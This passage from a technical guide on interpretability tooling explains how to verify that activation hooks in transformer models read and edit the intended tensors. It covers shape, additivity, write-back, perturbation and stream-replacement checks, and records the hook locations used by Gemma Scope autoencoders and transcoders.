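    watch(f"post{i}", block)

def run(ids, **new_edits):
    saved.clear(); edits.clear(); edits.update(new_edits)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(ids).logits
    return logits, dict(saved)

logits_a, a = run(ids_a)
logits_b, b = run(ids_b)                           # other text, same length
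```

### Shape and additivity

In Llama 3 8B, all three tensors should have the shape [3, 7, 4096]. Checking the shape catches errors from indexing a tensor instead of a tuple, or from hooking a fused projection. It can't distinguish tensors of equal width, and TransformerLens lists eight kinds of activation with the residual stream's shape, including the attention output and the normalised inputs.

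The additivity check uses the values. In any block that adds two contributions to a single stream, this difference should be close to zero:

```python
rest = a["post10"] - a["post9"] - a["attn10"] - a["mlp10"]
```

The check fails if someone mistakes the attention module's output in Gemma 2, or the MLP module's output in BLOOM, for the component's contribution. It passes if someone swaps the names of the attention and MLP outputs, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. It also passes if all four tensors come from block 9.

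In 16-bit formats the tolerance has to grow with the stream. A sequential block rounds twice, once for each addition, and in bfloat16 each rounding can shift a number by up to 1/256 of its size:

```
|rest| ≤ (|resid_mid| + |resid_post|) / 256        for each coordinate
```

The subtraction should run in float32, or it will add its own rounding errors. For a coordinate near 100, the bound is about 0.8. If attention adds only 0.3 there, the check would pass even with the attention contribution missing. Leaving out one contribution on purpose shows whether the check can detect its absence. If `rest` barely grows, the model needs to run in float32.

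For comparing the same tensor in two implementations, TransformerLens reports typical differences of less than 0.00005 in float32 with eager attention, and treats 0.0001 or more as suspicious. Its figure for bfloat16 is 0.01, which can't be a general limit for the residual stream, because a single rounding step near 100 is 0.5. AWS Neuron's *neuron framework equivalence*, a guide for moving models to Amazon's chips, uses a ratio instead:

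```
R = |new in bfloat16 − reference in float32| / |reference in bfloat16 − reference in float32|
```

A value near 1 means that the new implementation is about as far from the float32 result as the reference is when it runs in bfloat16. (The guide adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

If a difference could come from either rounding or a bug, TransformerLens recommends running both sides of the comparison in float64. Rounding errors shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a bug's effect stays roughly the same size.

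Tensors inside attention or the MLP can be checked with the equation for the next step, since the additivity equation doesn't cover them. The joined z vectors multiplied by W_O, plus any bias, should equal the attention module's output. Neuron activations multiplied by W_down should equal the MLP module's output.

### Writing back and changing

The next check writes a saved tensor back into a run on the same prompts:

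```python
same, _ = run(ids_a, attn10=lambda x: a["attn10"])
torch.allclose(same, logits_a, atol=1e-4)          # True
```

If a hook writes back the same values it read, later layers compute the same thing, so the logits shouldn't change. This check catches a hook that reads one tensor and overwrites another, and code that splits a tensor into heads and rejoins them in the wrong order. It doesn't catch a hook that reads and writes at the same wrong location, and it also passes if the hook never runs.

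A deliberate change covers that gap:

```python
noise = torch.randn_like(a["attn10"])
_, c = run(ids_a, attn10=lambda x: x + noise)
```

Everything up to `post9` should be identical in `a` and `c`, while `post10` and later tensors should differ. `mlp10` should also change in Llama, but not in Pythia. Random noise is safer than doubling the tensor, because a normalisation can cancel a change of scale. GPT-2's normalisation would also cancel the same number added to every coordinate.

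Changing the stream at a single token gives more information. If you edit only token 4 of `post9`, tokens 0 to 3 should stay the same in every later layer, because the causal mask hides token 4 from them. Expert-choice routing is an exception. In block 10 of a parallel model, the MLP output changes only at token 4, while the attention output can change at tokens 4, 5 and 6. This difference shows whether the two outputs have been swapped, even though editing one never affects the other in a parallel block.

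Comparing the input of "block 0" with the embeddings reveals a numbering error that shifts every label equally, such as counting blocks from 1. The comparisons between layers can't reveal this error.

### Replacing the whole stream

The last check copies resid_post from the second batch into the first, at every position:

```python
swapped, _ = run(ids_a, post10=lambda x: b["post10"])
torch.allclose(swapped, logits_b, atol=1e-4)       # True
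```

The model received the text of batch A but should return the logits of batch B. To see why, let r be the residual stream leaving block 10 at all positions, and let s be everything else that the later blocks receive. The rest of the model is a function G of these two:

```
A                     G(r_A, s_A)
B                     G(r_B, s_B)
A with B's stream     G(r_B, s_A)
```

The patched run matches B whenever s_A equals s_B. In Llama, s contains only the position numbers and the causal mask. Both depend on the prompt's length and padding, not its words, so the two prompts need the same length and padding. The copy has to include every position because later attention layers take keys and values from all of them.

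A *side channel* is any part of s that carries information about the prompt's content. Gemma 3n has several. Copying all four of its streams leaves out the separate embedding of the original token that each block also receives. Some of its later layers also reuse keys and values from an earlier layer. In models where text attends to an image or an encoder's output through separate attention layers, that input is also a side channel.

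The experimenter's setup can also leave part of prompt A's computation in place. During generation, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens still come from prompt A, so the check should process each whole prompt in one pass. Frozen routing also keeps part of A's computation. In vLLM, two tensors make up the stream, and replacing only one leaves the other in place.

Full replacement shows that the tensor carries everything the later layers use from the prompt, but not which layer it came from. The test would still pass if someone read and wrote at block 9 by mistake, or at resid_mid in a sequential block. The table below applies the checks to five mistakes.

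| Mistake | Shape | Additivity | Write-back | Deliberate change | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit lands one block early | misses | misses | misses | catches | misses |
| attention and MLP outputs swapped | misses | misses | misses | catches | does not apply |
| module output used as contribution in Gemma 2 | misses | catches | misses | misses | does not apply |
| edit hook never runs | misses | misses | misses | catches | catches |
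| only the active stream copied in Gemma 3n | misses | catches | misses | misses | catches |

### What nnterp and TransformerLens test

The four load-time tests in *nnterp* cover shapes, attention row sums, the effect of interventions and causality. They do not cover additivity, so BLOOM's MLP module could pass them. The row-sum test assumes an ordinary softmax. A correct hook on gpt-oss could fail it because part of each row's weight goes to the sink. *nnterp* still lists attention probabilities as work in progress for some models, including gpt-oss.

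nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds several details. The library tests attention probabilities only if the user has enabled them. It skips some tests if the user sets `allow_dispatch=False`, which delays loading the weights. It also warns the user if nobody has run the tests for the installed versions of nnsight and Hugging Face's library. Even after a pass, the model might transform the attention probabilities again before using them, so nnterp offers `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` to show where the hook sits in the code.

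According to the documentation, a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly". Clément Dumas himself describes the tests more cautiously, as sanity checks.

TransformerLens 3 has a larger benchmark suite that compares its results with other implementations. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, phase 1 compares the bridge with the raw Hugging Face model. Phases 2 and 3 compare it with the older `HookedTransformer`, first with raw weights and then with processed ones, and phase 4 uses GPT-2 to score the quality of generated text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs module* compares individual components with their Hugging Face equivalents.

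The suite skips phases 2 and 3 for architectures whose hooks have different shapes from those in the older class. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n module* lists only phases 1, 2 and 4 for Gemma 3n.

When the results disagree, the debugging guide recommends comparing hooks with Hugging Face outputs one layer at a time to find the first layer where they differ. It compares `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post` with `hidden_states[i+1]`. This pairing does not hold for the last block if the Hugging Face library normalises the final entry of `hidden_states`, as its GPT-2 code did in version 3.1.0.

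Matching logits show that the bridge computes the same function as the original model, but its hook names can still be wrong. For example, if an adapter swaps `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out`, the bridge still calls the same Hugging Face modules in the same order. The logits all match because a hook with no function attached returns its tensor unchanged. But anyone who ablates `hook_attn_out` removes the MLP output instead of the attention output.

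Comparing components is a stronger test but has a similar limit. It can confirm that `attn.hook_out` equals the output of Hugging Face's attention module, but in Gemma 2 that output is not the attention contribution.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) face a related problem with a simplified copy of a language model. They add correction terms so that the copy's outputs on a given prompt exactly match the original's, but warn that the two may still work by different mechanisms. To measure the difference, they perturb both and compare the responses. Hooks need to be tested the same way, so the checks above include deliberate changes.

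TransformerLens also keeps records of which models it has verified. The fields in its *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verification* module include the model, date, architecture and TransformerLens version. A record can also include notes or be marked invalid. It has no field for the model's revision or the version of Hugging Face's library, although the bridge runs that library's code.

### A record of the location

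Once a location passes the checks, a short record lets others find it again. For the attention contribution at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, it could look like this:

```
location         attention contribution, block 10, counting from 0
model            google/gemma-2-2b, with the commit hash of the weights
libraries        Hugging Face, PyTorch and hook library, with version numbers
equation         g ⊙ (Σ_h z^h W_O^h) / s
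shape            [prompt, token, 2304]
module path      model.layers.10.post_attention_layernorm, output
norm             after the post-attention norm
rotation         none on this tensor; queries and keys rotated earlier
heads            sum over 8 query heads, which share 4 key-value heads
tokens           last token; position 0 is the beginning-of-sequence token
weights          raw
precision        float32
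attention        eager
routing          none, dense model
```

Entries that don't apply should still appear, because a reader learns more from "routing: none" than from a missing line. For a mixture-of-experts model, the routing entry should state whether routing was recomputed during the edited run or frozen. If an expert was removed, the entry should also give the exact method.

Token positions are easy to get wrong when comparing models. By default, Hugging Face's tokenizers for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 put a beginning-of-sequence token first, but those for GPT-2 and Pythia don't. TransformerLens usually adds one for GPT-2, so position 5 in the same sentence can be a different token in each library.

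Publishing the first few numbers of the tensor for a fixed prompt also helps, because someone repeating the experiment can compare them before doing anything else. A vector's length would be less useful, since rotation doesn't change it.

A record of a location needs the equation even if it gives the module path, because one name in the code can refer to several values. In the Gemma 2 code of MaxText, Google's library for training models, the variable `attention_lnx` first holds the attention module's output, then the normalised contribution, and finally resid_mid, the sum of that contribution and the block's input.

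### "Attention output at layer 10" in four models

The next table shows the completed record for four models, using the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. All four records use raw weights, float32 precision, eager attention and the last token, with no routing. The library versions should also be the same.

| Entry | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
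| Revision | commit hash | `step143000`, the final checkpoint | commit hash | commit hash |
| Equation | Σ_h z^h W_O^h + b_O | Σ_h z^h W_O^h + b_O | Σ_h z^h W_O^h | g ⊙ (Σ_h z^h W_O^h) / s |
| Module path | `transformer.h.10.attn` | `gpt_neox.layers.10.attention` | `model.layers.10.self_attn` | `model.layers.10.post_attention_layernorm` |
| Part of the output | first item of tuple | first item of tuple | first item of tuple | whole tensor |
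| Width | 768 | 768 | 4,096 | 2,304 |
| Norm between W_O and the stream | none | none | none | RMSNorm, already applied |
| Rotated part of each query and key | none | 16 of 64 numbers | all 128 | all 256 |
| Query heads, key-value heads | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 32, 8 | 8, 4 |
| Default weight processing would | subtract the mean | subtract the mean | leave it unchanged | leave it unchanged |
| Same block's MLP receives it | yes | no | yes | yes |
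| Blocks that follow | 1 | 1 | 21 | 15 |

The equations are comparable because each gives the complete vector that attention adds to the stream. Adding a vector at these locations therefore has the same immediate effect in all four models. This would not be true if Gemma 2's `self_attn` were used instead. Zeroing this vector also removes the output bias in GPT-2 and Pythia, which the other two models don't have.

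The measured effects are less comparable, because only Pythia's exclude the response of the same block's MLP.

"Layer 10" can refer to different relative depths in different models. It is the eleventh of 12 blocks in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the eleventh of 32 in Llama and of 26 in Gemma 2. An edit there passes through one more block in GPT-2 and 21 more in Llama. Matching relative depth would pair GPT-2's block 10 with about block 28 in Llama and block 23 in Gemma 2, although blocks at the same relative depth do not necessarily perform the same function.

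Head numbers and residual stream coordinates don't correspond between models. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 768-dimensional residual streams, so code could copy a vector from one to the other without raising an error, but the result would be meaningless. Steering strengths are easier to compare when expressed as a fraction of the residual stream's typical norm at the steered layer.

### Sites of published sparse autoencoders

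A sparse autoencoder works only on the kind of activation it was trained on, so anyone who publishes one has to describe a location. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2 and chose three sites per layer, counting layers from 0:

| Site in the paper | Tensor | Width in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| attention head outputs | joined z vectors, before W_O and the post-attention norm | 2,048 |
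| MLP outputs | after the post-MLP norm, so the MLP contribution | 2,304 |
| post-MLP residual stream | resid_post | 2,304 |

The MLP site comes after its normalisation, so a feature there is already a direction in the residual stream. The attention site comes before the output projection and normalisation, which turn a feature d into g ⊙ (d W_O) / s. For a given feature, the direction of this vector is fixed, but its length varies with s from token to token.

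The site also affects how to interpret evaluation scores. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the language model's loss rose more at the residual-stream site than at the other two, even though the reconstructions missed a similar share of the variance at all three. They suggest that an error in one component's output matters less because that component supplies only a small part of the stream. A larger rise in loss at resid_post is therefore not a sign of a worse autoencoder.

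The paper provides several other entries for the record. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision and excluded activations at beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, so the autoencoders never learned to reconstruct those. They rescaled activations during training but built the scale into the published weights, so users should supply unscaled activations. The description of the sites does not include a module path, model revision or attention implementation.

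Neuronpedia's *24-GEMMASCOPE-ATT-65K* page labels one of these autoencoders "Attention Out", but lists its hook name as `blocks.24.attn.hook_z`, which agrees with the paper. The label alone would suggest a tensor with 2,304 numbers per token, but the tensor at that hook has 2,048.

The autoencoder expects the eight z vectors joined end to end, but `hook_z` doesn't always return them that way. In TransformerLens' older class, it returns them separated by head, so the user has to join them. In the newer class, it returns them already joined unless the user turns on compatibility mode.

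Two other fields on the page could mislead. The page lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, an input of 0.5 gives 0, whereas ReLU would return 0.5 and make the feature appear active. The dataset field names a public version of the Pile, but Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like that used for the first Gemma models. The field may describe the source of the page's example text instead.

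Neuronpedia lists the hook point of the GPT-2 small autoencoder `3-RES-JB` as `blocks.3.hook_resid_pre`, along with 32-bit precision, a context of 128 tokens and the OpenWebText dataset. The hook point specifies that the autoencoder reads the input to block 3, which the label "Residual Stream" alone would not. Gemma Scope's residual-stream autoencoder for layer 3 reads the output of block 3, so the two "layer 3" autoencoders read locations one block apart.

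Neither Neuronpedia page lists the library version, the model revision, the weight processing or the excluded tokens. Weight processing matters most for GPT-2, where the hook name can refer to a centred or an uncentred stream. A user can find out which was used by running the autoencoder on both and comparing the reconstruction errors.

### Inputs and outputs of transcoders

A *transcoder* is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. It needs a location record for each, and the input location is harder to identify. Google's download page for the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, describes the input only as the input to the MLP sublayer. That could mean resid_mid, the normalised vector û or the scaled vector û ⊙ g. All three have 2,304 numbers, so their size doesn't distinguish them.

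Lieberum and colleagues state in an appendix that they folded the scale g of the norm before the MLP into the MLP's weights and trained on the vector just after the norm, so the right input is û. Their loading code for TransformerLens folds the norms before attention, the MLP and the unembedding, and turns off centring. The norms after attention and the MLP can't be folded this way.

In Hugging Face's unprocessed model, the output of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` is û ⊙ g. Dividing it by g gives û, the transcoder's input. Gemma's code stores g − 1, so the divisor is 1 plus the stored weight. RMSNorm without a scale gives every vector a root mean square of 1, so a convenient check is that û has length √2304 = 48 at every token, apart from the effect of ε.

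The transcoders' output target is less certain. The appendix describes it as the MLP sublayer's output and doesn't mention the norm that follows the MLP. The target is probably the MLP contribution, the tensor after that norm, because the MLP autoencoders use that tensor and the appendix describes the transcoders' training as otherwise nearly identical. Comparing a transcoder's prediction with the tensors before and after the norm would show which one is the target.

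In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept the same three autoencoder sites for Gemma 3 and trained transcoders for every layer. They define the transcoder input as the "pre-MLP residual stream" and add in brackets that it comes just after the norm. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page describes the input to the transcoders that span several layers as the residual stream just before each MLP, without mentioning the norm. The page also uses the name `attn_out_all` for the attention site's folders, although the paper places that site before the output projection.

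Some of the Gemma 3 transcoders also have a linear shortcut from input to output:

```
prediction = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x
```

If someone mistakenly used resid_mid as x, and it was ten times as long as the normalised vector, the shortcut term would be about ten times too large, even if the features f were correct. The definition leaves open whether x includes the scale g, and including it also changes the shortcut term.

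Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They describe the input as the "residual stream activations at layer ℓ" and the target as the MLP's output. This doesn't specify whether the input is taken before or after attention, or before or after normalization. They trained these transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model, neither of which has public weights, so outside researchers can't test the possible input locations. Anyone who applies the method to an open model has to choose a location and record it.
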